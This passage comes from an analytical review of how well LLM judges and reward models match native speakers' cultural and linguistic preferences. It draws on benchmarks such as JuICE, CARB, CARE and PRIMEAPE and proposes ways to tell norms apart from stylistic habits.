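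*JuICE* divides these into "thin" and "thick" errors, terms that go back to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin error is a simple language mistake or a false fact that anyone could look up, such as a degree course that an Indonesian university does not offer. A thick error is one of connotation or cultural fit. One story set in Indonesia treats the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many readers there associate it with funerals and spirits. In a story set in Bangladesh, a character sits in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A fact-checker would not flag this, because Bangladesh does have coffee shops.

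Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those that Gemini found and 24.0% of those that GPT found. These shares are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. GPT marked more errors per response than the human annotators did in six of the seven country-language combinations, so its low share partly reflects the many thin errors it marked. A better measure is how many of the confirmed errors a judge can find.

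The best of the ten main judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the confirmed errors, and just under half of the passages it marked were confirmed errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 marked fewer passages and was right about a larger share of them, but it found only 36% of the errors. The six best judges' results depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Thin or thick | Share found by the six best judges |
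|---|---|---|
| Mechanical language mistake | Thin | 36–72% |
| False fact about the culture | Thin | 38–69% |
| Claim about a culture that is too broad or too narrow | Thick | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation | Thick | 25–55% |
| Missing local context | Thick | 19–31% |

The full set favours Gemini and GPT models because two of them were used to build it. When the researchers counted only the errors that people had found, no judge caught more than 48%. The length of the texts does not fully explain this. In a second test, the judge checked one sentence at a time for errors, with the full response for context. The best F1 rose only to 0.57, and missing context was still the hardest category.

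Judge models seem to miss some errors because they haven't been told what to look for. When the researchers gave the open model Gemma 4 both definitions of the error types and worked examples, the share of errors it found rose from 34% to 39%. The gain was larger for thick errors (6.8 percentage points) than for thin ones (4.5). But false alarms also rose, so F1 increased only from 0.43 to 0.44. With such guidance, two Gemini models found 10 to 12 percentage points more of the thick cultural errors, but their F1 fell slightly. When the examples showed only thin errors, Gemma found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories. So judges have some local knowledge that they don't use without guidance, but most of the gap remains even with it.

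One result doesn't fit the knowledge view. Averaged over 14 models, F1 was lowest for responses about the United States (0.21) and highest for Bengali responses about Bangladesh (0.42), although the judges' training data must have included far more about America. The researchers warn against comparing countries this way. The American responses had the highest proportion of thick errors, while the Bengali ones were full of plain language mistakes. Americans also disagreed more about what counts as an error, accepting only 64% of the errors that another American had marked, against 87% for Bengali. A comparison within one country is a little safer, and it supports the knowledge view better. In Indonesia, the share of thick errors that judges found was 7 points higher in English responses than in Indonesian ones, and the share of thin errors was 3 points higher.

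### From missed errors to wrong labels

*JuICE* measures error detection and contains no preference labels, but a small calculation shows what missed errors could do to them. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one lacks local context. A judge notices this 25% of the time and otherwise guesses:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

The judge picks the better answer 62.5% of the time. If the flaw were a false fact that the judge noticed 60% of the time, it would do so 80% of the time.

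If a judge guesses at random when it lacks knowledge, its guesses should cancel out over many pairs, adding noise to the labels but not bias. In practice, though, the judge will choose based on whatever it can detect, such as fluency or detail. If the models that write the answers put characters in coffee shops by default, and write those scenes more fluently, the judge will keep rewarding coffee shops. A language model trained on the labels would then sound American even though the judge had no preference about the setting.

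Some thick errors do concern norms. One response included the claim that visitors to Indonesia need to dress modestly only at religious sites. Indonesian annotators objected because people there expect modest dress in most public places, including malls and markets. A judge model that passes this sentence may lack this information, or it may have the information but give the norm too little weight to penalize the response, and the missed error alone doesn't show which.

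### Ten cultures, four answers

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that is closer to preference labelling. It has 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, which are labelled by language. "Arabic" covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. Hindi is not included. The prompts test everyday cultural knowledge, values, use of language (mostly idioms) and safety. The judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

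A strong model wrote the right answer using the question and a reference text about the culture. Other models wrote most of the wrong answers using a text about a different culture. For example, a question about China might come with American or Mexican material on the same subject. The table gives the percentage of right choices for two leading prompted models and two leading reward models.

| Judge | Type | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | English | All ten cultures |
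|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Prompted | 81.4 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 78.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 74.9 | 67.6 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 71.9 | 66.9 | 73.6 | 77.5 | 71.0 |

The best score in Arabic was GPT-4.1's 70.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute differences between languages to how much training text is available, but that can't explain why GPT-4.1 did almost as badly in English. They trace the English result to questions about language use on which the wrong answers were nearly as good as the right one. So, as with *JuICE*, some of the difference between languages comes from how hard the items are.

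Values were the hardest of the four subjects and gave the least consistent results across cultures. Either American values or missing knowledge could explain this. A judge with American values would often reject the right answer to a question about Iraq. The questions came from the World Values Survey, so a judge without knowledge of Iraqi opinion would also fail. The scores don't separate these explanations because they don't show which culture the chosen wrong answers came from. A judge with American values should pick wrong answers built on American material more often than those built on Mexican material, while a judge that only lacked knowledge should show no such preference.

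The labels treated as correct did not come from native annotators either. Student annotators checked a sample after reading the source material for the local knowledge. They agreed with one another on the right answers 72% of the time, so differences of two or three points between judges mean little.

Judges did best on safety, where most scores were around 80%. Half of the safety prompts come from RTP-LX, a collection that de Wynter and colleagues made to test whether models can evaluate toxic language in many languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes it as about 1,000 prompts, some professionally translated from English and others written by hand to draw out abuse specific to one culture. Translated abuse resembles a thin error because the offence is usually plain in any language, while an insult that only local people would recognise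 is closer to a thick one. A single safety score combines the two, so 80% doesn't show that judges recognise local insults.

### Content or surface?

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the judges' scores respond to. They took 100 items on cultural knowledge from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and altered the answers in four ways:

- They changed the cultural content itself but left the name of the culture in place.
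- They removed the name of the culture.
- They translated the answer into another language.
- They rephrased the sentences.

A judge that follows the content should react strongly to the first change and hardly at all to the other three. Of the ten judges, only the best reward model and the two best prompted models did this. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes than to the change of content.

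This is direct evidence that surface features can outweigh local knowledge, though the count of seven probably overstates it. A user who asks a question in Arabic has good reason to mark down an answer in another language, so a judge that does the same is not making a mistake. For the prompted models, the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as text, not which answer it would label as better. Rephrasing a sentence changes its probability even if the model would rate it just as highly. The test also covers only facts, so a judge could pass it and still apply foreign values.

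Which judges followed content is stronger evidence than how many did. Those that did had the highest benchmark scores, which suggests that relying on surface features is a flaw of weaker judges and not a permanent property of model judging.

### The same language, different communities

National cultures are a coarse unit for testing local knowledge. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities read 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. They scored each story from 0 to 100 for how well its words and pictures fitted their community. Five judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, scored the same stories on the same scale. The Xichangana stories, set in Mozambique, were in Portuguese, and the rest were in English.

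| Community | Agreement among local raters (1 = perfect) | Correlation between judges and local raters |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

The contrast between the Luo and AmaXhosa results is the strongest evidence here for missing knowledge. All five judges tracked the Luo scores closely, but none had a statistically reliable correlation with the AmaXhosa scores. Language and rater disagreement cannot explain this difference, because both sets of stories were in English and AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as Luo raters did. One AmaXhosa participant found *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, described as a food, a mistake that a judge without the relevant knowledge could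 easily miss.

Local raters gave the Xichangana stories an average score of 24.5, while the judges scored them in the 60s, 35 to 45 points too high. A constant excess, however large, would leave preference labels unchanged. The modest correlation between the judges' and raters' scores matters more, but it is partly due to the raters, who gave nearly all the stories similar low marks and disagreed about the rest. For Kikuyu stories, two judges' scores were 14 to 16 points too low. Because the errors change direction from one community to the next, they don't look like the result of a single foreign standard.

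The participants' complaints show how varied the missing knowledge is. *Sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish, turned up in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories. The Portuguese of the Xichangana stories was fluent but sounded Brazilian. Other stories contained no mistakes but were generic, with nothing to place them anywhere. One participant complained about manners, saying that in Mozambique keeping a hat on during a hospital consultation shows a lack of respect. As with modest dress in Indonesia, a high score from a judge model can't show whether the model lacked knowledge of the rule or gave it little weight.

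### Honorifics and indirect criticism

Some of the clearest failures in judging politeness happen before a judge could apply any norm, even though judges seem likely to impose their norms here, since people learn politeness as rules about how to treat others.

Korean speakers choose verb endings to suit their relationship with the listener. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) evaluated in-car assistants that had to keep to one of three levels: *hae* (casual), *haeyo* (polite) or *hapsyo* (formal). Judge models had to say whether an answer used the required level throughout. Their agreement with human annotators was only 0.69, largely because they confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. Adding a simple check of each sentence's ending raised agreement to 0.94. For *hapsyo* alone, the check raised agreement by 52 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

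These judges misread the endings, and a rule about suffixes corrected most of their errors. Nobody had asked them which politeness level they preferred. If the same judge labelled a pair in which one answer was too familiar for the occasion, it might treat both as equally polite and choose between them on other grounds. A Korean developer could then end up with an assistant that is rude to customers, and could blame American informality when the cause was the judge's failure to tell the levels apart.

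Indirect criticism can also be hard for a judge to recognise. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reports how well a judge identified the politeness strategy in people's feedback on recitals, presentations and similar performances. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the annotators' access to each speaker's private rating of the performance, which the judge was not shown. Someone who says "It was interesting" after privately rating a performance 0 out of 3 is plainly being tactful. Native speakers labelling a preference pair lack such ratings too, although they may have a better sense of when faint praise is criticism. The study doesn't compare cultures, so it can't show whether they do.

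### Confidence, flattery and familiar style

Habits of style should be easiest to see when two answers have the same content. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, built such pairs from 320 factual questions. In their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, each answer appears in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), once as a flat statement and once with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a reference answer and could return a tie.

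| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. The other four were ties, all in Hindi. The judge picked an assertive wrong answer over a hedged correct one only twice, so the preference acts as a tie-breaker and almost never overrides the facts. This can still matter in preference labelling, where many pairs contain two acceptable answers, because a language model trained on the labels could learn to stop expressing doubt.

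The judge showed no such preference when it saw one answer at a time. It accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. But this test measured only whether it accepted answers as correct, so a preference for one style was unlikely to show. Scoring each answer for helpfulness might have revealed one.

In an earlier pilot with 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik then found that some of their Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, and the difference disappeared once they rewrote the templates. The apparent bias against hedging had come largely from bad Hindi, and anyone who tests judges in several languages could be misled in the same way.

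The benchmark has limits. It tests one small judge, the assertive answers look more like the reference answer given to the judge, and no human raters labelled the pairs. A person might also choose the assertive answer to a simple factual question, because "I think" adds nothing when the fact is certain.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how models and people choose between ordinary answers and versions that exaggerate one feature. Prompted judges favoured the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models also favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did, but were closer to human preferences on structured answers. This preference for vagueness complicates any claim that judges simply prefer directness, since an answer can sound confident and still say very little.

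Reward models may also favour a style because it is familiar. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether they score text higher or lower when it resembles the output of particular language models. On average, this resemblance explains about 1% of the variation in how they rank answers, and for individual models it explains 4% to 16%. That is enough to matter when two answers are close, but too little to account for the errors that *JuICE* records.

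### Two ways of speaking English

If judges reward one manner of speaking, people who use the same language differently should receive different scores. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Invisible Filters* with practice job interviews in English, 99 from India and 95 from the United Kingdom and Ireland. They removed names and places from the transcripts, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each candidate from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

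Both judges gave the UK group higher scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling, but only GPT-4o did so for self-promotion. After the researchers adjusted for variety of vocabulary, sentence length, ease of reading, and the frequency of hedging and assertive words, the UK group still led by 0.44 points on hireability and 0.83 on storytelling. In a separate test, changing the names on Indian transcripts to suggest a different caste or region made no significant difference. The judges seem to have responded to how candidates spoke or what they said, rather than to who they appeared to be.

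Something other than cultural bias could explain the gap. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had better work experiences to describe. Automatic transcription may also have made more errors with Indian accents. No human recruiters scored the interviews, so it is unknown how much of the gap would also appear in human scores.

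In the hiring study, neither hedging nor assertive words had a significant effect on any of the four ratings, so the study isn't evidence that judges penalise Indian candidates for sounding unsure. The judges scored each interview separately, which fits with Datta and Baitalik's finding that the preference for assurance appears when a judge compares two answers side by side.

### Is a taste for directness a norm?

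Defenders of the values view can reasonably reply that manners differ between countries, including how plainly people speak and whether they qualify their statements. A judge that rewards confident wording in Hindi and Bengali may therefore be applying an American idea of good communication. In their view, calling this preference a "habit of style" only hides the norm.

The PolyJudge-Uncertain results can't settle the matter, because a habit of style and a judge that imposed one country's manners on everybody would both produce near-identical figures in the four language varieties. The results also cover hedges that express doubt about a fact, such as "I think" before the name of a capital city, rather than hedges that protect someone's feelings, as in "I'm afraid I may be busy that evening". A culture can value both plain facts and gentle refusals, so results for the first kind of hedge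 are weak evidence about the second.

Directness in general is unlikely to be the norm that English-trained judges impose. In their analysis of CARB, Zhang and colleagues describe English politeness as relying heavily on hedging, indirectness and tactful changes of subject. One example asks how to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. Reward models chose the right answer, which offers thanks, an excuse and the hope of joining another time, over a brisker refusal. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) provides similar evidence about prompts, reporting that models gave better answers to polite prompts in English, indirect ones in Hindi and blunt, engaged ones in Spanish. However, the differences are small and vary by model, and the study did not examine judging.

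A better test would vary the situation, because manners depend on it. Suppose researchers write pairs of Korean answers in which one answer is more direct than the other. In half of the pairs, the answers respond to factual questions, and in the other half they decline invitations. The table shows invented figures for how often each rater would choose the more direct answer.

| Rater | Factual question | Declining an invitation |
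|---|---|---|
| Korean raters | 60% | 10% |
| American raters | 80% | 30% |
| Judge with American manners | 80% | 30% |
| Judge with a habit of rewarding assurance | 95% | 90% |

A judge with American manners would become less direct when Americans do, and would score 1 on the shift index in both situations. The judge with a habit would ignore the situation. Its index would be 1.75 for factual questions and 4 for invitations, far beyond the Americans it was supposedly imitating:

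(0.60 − 0.95) / (0.60 − 0.80) = 1.75

(0.10 − 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.30) = 4

This test requires human labels from both countries, because a preference that American raters don't share can't be an American norm, however consistently the judge applies it. The excess preference for flattery in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* doesn't qualify as an American norm, since people in that study were about evenly split.

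Researchers would also have to show that the judge can detect the difference that supposedly affects its preferences. They could ask it which of two Korean answers is more formal, or which refusal is gentler, before asking which answer is better. If it can't tell, as often happened with *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, its label reflects a failure to distinguish the answers. If it correctly identifies the gentler refusal and then rates it lower, missing knowledge doesn't explain the label, and the comparison with American raters can show whether the preference is a norm or a habit of style.

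Existing studies provide only parts of such a test. GPT-4o-mini preferred assertive statements of fact, and the reward models in the CARB example preferred a tactful refusal. If a single judge showed both preferences in Korean or Hindi as well as in English, its choices would look more like learned English conventions of politeness than a fixed preference for confident wording.

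## The case that judges mostly agree with native speakers

A third view is that judges mostly agree with native speakers, which leaves little disagreement for differences in values, knowledge or style to explain. In several comparisons, judges and native speakers gave similar ratings or picked the same answers, and people who explained their own choices rarely mentioned values. If these results hold generally, judges impose their norms on few labels, and a developer who replaces a judge with native speakers gains little for the extra cost.

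### Native ratings of cultural questions

One of the highest agreement figures comes from CARE, which Guo and colleagues built and successfully used to train models to give better answers on cultural subjects. To find a judge for the results, they compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of native speakers.

CARE contains 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese. About two-thirds concern the home culture of the language, and the rest concern others, such as American or German culture. Native speakers picked cultural questions out of general training sets, translated others from English collections of cultural facts, and wrote about 650 new ones. Questions about social norms and everyday life were scarce because people seldom write down customs that everyone around them shares. The native speakers therefore searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and read what people had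 noticed after moving abroad.

Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters scored nine models' answers. The Chinese and Arab raters were international students, and the Japanese raters were graduates who had lived abroad. Nine more native speakers then each rated answers to 75 of the questions. Their ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.89 for Chinese, 0.90 for Arabic and 0.93 for Japanese. Agreement was also high on social norms, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Arabic and 0.96 for the other two languages. However, only one of the extra raters checked the Arabic answers, and three Arab raters can't represent every Arabic-speaking country.

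GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the native ones at 0.93, so it agreed with native speakers about as well as they agreed with one another. Another of the reported measures, Kendall's tau, is easier to relate to preference labels. It is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o's tau was 0.733. Ignoring ties, this means that it ordered about 87% of pairs as the native raters did:

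(1 + 0.733) / 2 ≈ 0.87

The native raters' own figures, between 0.71 and 0.77, work out at about 86% to 89%.

These pairs are probably easier than the ones a judge usually labels. Guo and colleagues give one figure for all the ratings together, so many of the comparisons are probably between answers to different questions. The models also differed widely in quality. On Japanese culture, for example, GPT-4o gave Mistral-7B's answers an average of 2.3 out of 10 and its own 8.3. A judge can reach a high correlation on such a mixture by separating very bad answers from good ones.

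### What the reference answer supplied

GPT-4o's prompt also included a reference answer written by a person, which an ordinary labelling judge doesn't have. One question in CARE is whether it is appropriate in China to address older people by their first names. According to the human answer, people usually consider this disrespectful and use titles such as "uncle" or "grandmother" instead. A judge that defaulted to American norms could still mark responses to this question correctly, because the reference answer gives the Chinese custom.

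The raters saw the reference answers too, and were told to rely on them. They had to score any answer containing wrong information below 6 and give correct answers more points for useful detail. The correlation of 0.93 therefore largely reflects how similarly GPT-4o and the raters checked answers against the same references.

GPT-4o might have done nearly as well without the human reference answers, because it could evidently produce much of their content itself. When it answered the norm questions without them, its answers averaged 8.7 for China, 8.8 for the Arab world and 7.7 for Japan. GPT-4o scored these answers itself, but it could see the human answers when it did. The judges in *JuICE*, however, had no reference answers, and none of them caught even half of the errors that local readers had found.

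A more serious limitation is that CARE's norm questions mostly ask for facts. Whether people in China consider first names disrespectful has a correct answer, and a judge can recognise it even if its own norms differ. But when a user asks for advice on telling a father-in-law that he is wrong, the better answer may depend on whose norms the judge applies. Guo and colleagues also left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. CARE's questions about opinions are mild. For example, one asks whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the reference answer is that some do and many don't.

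### Chinese pairs without a reference answer

Jin and colleagues ran a test that is closer to ordinary labelling and needed no reference answers. Three native speakers compared 300 pairs of Chinese answers and could declare a tie. Six models, including GPT-4, labelled the same pairs.

| Annotator | Agreement with the other two annotators | Agreement with the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77–79% | 74–80% |
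| 2 | 79–80% | 83–90% |
| 3 | 77–80% | 81–85% |

On average, a model and a person agreed on 83% of the pairs, while two people agreed on only 78%. It may seem odd that a model can agree with people better than they agree with one another, but this happens if people make occasional slips. Suppose each annotator departs at random from a judgement they all broadly share on 12% of pairs. Ignoring ties, two annotators agree when both follow the shared judgement or both depart from it:

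0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.79

A judge that always followed the shared judgement would agree with each annotator 88% of the time. One that departed from it on 7% of pairs would agree 83% of the time, as the six models did on average:

0.93 × 0.88 + 0.07 × 0.12 ≈ 0.83

By this rough estimate, the models' labels were wrong by Chinese speakers' standards on only about one pair in fourteen. This is the best evidence that judges mostly agree with native speakers, because the judges had no answer key and produced the kind of label developers use.

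It covers only one language, though, and a narrow range of prompts. GPT-4 and another model wrote the prompts by working through 724 subjects from China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees. The catalogue includes law and the humanities, where norms can matter, but for most exam-style questions the better answer is the more correct or complete one. The annotators were doctoral students with research interests in computer science, and they may share more assumptions with one another and with the models than Chinese speakers in general do.

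Jin and colleagues may also have made the task easier by the way they selected answers. They collected answers from 65 models, the largest of which had several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and chose five dissimilar ones per prompt, always including GPT-4's.

The models agreed with one another on about 90% to 96% of the pairs. Of the six, DeepSeek had the highest average agreement with the annotators (84%) and Qwen the lowest (79%), and both were made in China. If the other models had been imposing foreign norms, both Chinese models should have had an advantage. But prompts like these would have given even a judge with strong American norms few chances to apply them.

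### How often people mention values

The agreement view also rests on the claim that few preferences depend on values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested this with PRISM, the collection that also supplied the questions for *EVALUESTEER*. They used only the conversations that PRISM classes as guided by values or controversy, where values were most likely to matter. PRISM's participants had explained their choices in their own words, and a language model sorted these explanations by the reason or reasons they gave.

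| Reason for preferring an answer | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the participant's values | 11.4% |

Yao and colleagues also measured how far the chosen and rejected answers differed in the values they expressed, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include conformity and self-direction. If values drove the choices, people should mention them more often when the answers differ more. People mentioned values in 5.7% of explanations for the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference, 15.5% for the next quarter, 13.9% for the third, and only 10.4% for the quarter with the largest difference.

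CARE also suggests that an ordinary set of prompts may contain almost no questions about social norms. Its annotators selected 1,427 questions about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture from general training sets, and only 26 of these concerned social norms. Cultural questions were themselves uncommon in those sets. For example, the annotators kept only 457 of the 14,210 items in the largest Arabic source.

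Both counts probably miss some of the pairs that matter. CARE's annotators looked for questions specific to a culture, so they would not have counted a request for advice about a strict father, even though the best reply may differ between Cairo and Chicago. In PRISM, people may describe a preference based on norms as one based on helpfulness. Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a job in another city, and one answer suggests talking to her parents first. She might call that answer more helpful without mentioning family duty, because she sees it as good advice.

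PRISM is also an English-language collection, and people who are comfortable discussing values with a model in English may be less attached to local norms than people who would write in Hindi or Arabic. The 11.4% also includes disagreements between people from the same country, since values are personal, and these disagreements are unrelated to whether judges impose their norms.

### Results for Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba

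The evidence for high agreement comes mainly from languages with a lot of written text online. *PRIMEAPE* tests agreement in languages with less. The researchers translated 20 English prompts by hand into six languages, and five models answered each prompt. Pairing the answers gave 200 pairs each for Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba. Native or near-native speakers compared the answers for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing a winner or a tie each time. Twelve judge models made the same comparisons.

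The table shows how often four leading judges matched the annotators, as a percentage averaged over the five qualities. The last row shows the score a judge would get by always giving the most common label for each quality.

| Judge | English | Hindi | Urdu | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.3 | 83.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 58.9 | 78.8 | 64.3 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.6 | 81.3 | 53.4 | 59.8 |
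| Qwen3-32B | 59.4 | 77.1 | 66.2 | 37.1 |
| Most common label | 65.4 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 69.4 |

The Hindi results support the agreement view because all four judges matched the Hindi annotators far more often than the English ones. If the judges applied English speakers' standards, we would expect the reverse. The English scores barely changed when the researchers counted only the prompts shared by all seven languages, so the extra English prompts don't explain the difference.

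Some of the difference comes from how the annotators used ties. For overall quality, the Hindi annotators declared a tie in only 2% of pairs, compared with 33.5% for the Urdu annotators. Judges return ties less often than people do, so they score higher when the annotators also avoid them. Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language in everyday speech, so poor command of Urdu is an unlikely reason for Gemini's drop from 83% in Hindi to 68% in Urdu. The Hindi annotators also preferred the longer answer in nearly 87% of overall comparisons, so a judge that rewarded length would often have matched them by accident. One person labelled each pair and another reviewed the label, so it is hard to tell whether the labels reflect a community's standards or an annotator's habits.

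Yoruba is a clearer exception. Only Gemini and GPT-5 did better than always choosing the most common label would, and by less than four points. Qwen3-32B returned no valid verdict in about a quarter of cases. Developers can't assume that the agreement found in Chinese extends to languages with much less training text.

The five best judges also made many of the same errors. Their average kappa was 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with the annotators. On naturalness, where local expectations seem most likely to matter, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. All five gave the same verdict against the annotator's in 8.9% of comparisons. In more than half of these, the annotator saw a tie and the judges picked a winner. That leaves at most about 4% of comparisons in which all five disagreed with an annotator who preferred one answer. The shared errors could reflect a common norm, but a common stylistic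 habit would produce them too.

*PRIMEAPE* provides little evidence about local norms because its Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba prompts are translations of requests made in English. The researchers also preferred prompts that needed no specialist knowledge to judge. This process would not produce a prompt about wedding gifts in Lagos or how to address a mother-in-law in Lucknow. A judge could do well on all 20 prompts and still apply American manners to such questions, or do badly on the prompts for reasons unrelated to norms.

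### What 90% agreement can hide

The two parts of the agreement view weaken each other. If only a small share of preferences depends on values, overall agreement mostly measures everything else, so a high figure is poor evidence about values.

In an invented example, native speakers and two judges label 1,000 Arabic pairs, 100 of which differ in norms. Both judges agree with the native speakers on 900 pairs.

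| Judge | Agreement on the 900 other pairs | Agreement on the 100 norm pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes scattered errors | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 90% |
| Favours one foreign norm | 882 (98%) | 18 (18%) | 90% |

The judge that favours a foreign norm agrees with native speakers more often than the other judge on ordinary pairs, but it contradicts them on 82 of the 100 pairs where norms matter. Cohen's kappa would not reveal this either, because it is 0.8 for both judges if the first and second answers win equally often. A developer who saw only the overall figures would have no reason to prefer either judge.

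More generally, when a tenth of the pairs differ in norms:

overall agreement = 0.9 × agreement on other pairs + 0.1 × agreement on norm pairs

Overall agreement could be 90% while agreement on the norm pairs is anywhere from 0% to 100%. Similarly, the estimated 7% departure rate for the six models that labelled Chinese pairs could reflect scattered errors or a consistent bias on a small group of pairs.

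When the judge's labels are used to train a model, its 98% agreement with native speakers on ordinary pairs doesn't make up for its bias on the 100 norm pairs. A model can't learn how to treat one's parents from a pair about algebra, so it learns that from the norm pairs, where 82 of the labels are the opposite of what native speakers prefer.

Defenders of the agreement view can reply that norms matter in fewer than a tenth of pairs in ordinary use, and the counts from CARE suggest they are right. If norms mattered in only 1% of pairs, a judge that got all of them wrong would lose just one percentage point of overall agreement. That would reassure someone building a coding assistant more than someone building an assistant that people consult about marriage or grief, where norms might matter often and an overall figure from general prompts would not apply.

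Covering more languages does not solve this problem. MENLO (Whitehouse et al., 2026) is the broadest human-rated set that *PRIMEAPE* lists, with 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties. It can test whether agreement extends beyond a few major languages, but it averages only 137 pairs per variety. If a tenth of those pairs differed in norms, each variety would have about 14. Random guessing would match native speakers on at least 10 of 14 about 9% of the time.

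Measuring agreement on norm pairs to within five percentage points takes about 400 of them in each language. Finding that many by chance would take about 4,000 ordinary pairs if a tenth differed in norms, and about 40,000 if a hundredth did. Writing 400 pairs for the purpose would be much cheaper.

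## Whether a judge's preference changes with the language

Researchers could also translate pairs of answers written to differ in norms and see whether a judge changes its choices. If it applies one set of norms everywhere, it should choose the same answers in Hindi as in English, but if it adapts to the language, its choices should move towards those of Hindi speakers.

A changed choice doesn't by itself show that a judge has adapted, because the judge may just be unreliable. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Indian raters choose the answer advising deference to one's parents 60% of the time, and that a judge chooses it 30% of the time in English. If the judge fails to understand 40% of the pairs in Hindi and guesses on those, its share rises:

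0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38

The judge has moved eight percentage points towards the Indian raters only because its comprehension is worse. Choices that stay the same across languages are ambiguous too, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also be consistent.

Researchers have mostly studied judges' consistency across languages separately from models' values. Tests of judges in several languages use answers that are right or wrong, so they can show whether a judge's verdicts change with the language but not which norms it applies. Studies of values usually ask models for their own opinions, not which of two answers is better.

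### One answer in many languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on answers with the same meaning in different languages. The tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue, and together covered 25 languages. The judges assessed one answer at a time, either marking it correct or incorrect or grading it from 1 to 5. Every answer was a reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all.

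The study measures consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It treats each language as a rater, so a judge's verdicts in Hindi count as one rater's and its verdicts in German as another's.

Fu and Liu give an average of about 0.3. Their results for each judge and task average somewhat less, about 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. These are low figures, but they don't mean that the judges usually contradicted themselves. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, accepted 96.9% of the answers in the question-answering task, and its kappa was 0.30. At that rate of acceptance, chance alone would make two languages agree on 93.9% of answers, so the actual agreement was:

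0.939 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 0.957

GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, for its verdicts on summaries. It accepted only 65.6% of them, so chance agreement would be 54.9%, and a kappa of 0.54 implies actual agreement of about 79%. GPT-4o therefore changed its verdict between two languages about 21% of the time, while the other judge, which had a lower kappa, did so only about 4% of the time. Kappa can show that a judge's few rejections fell on different answers in different languages, but it is a poor guide to how many labels would change.

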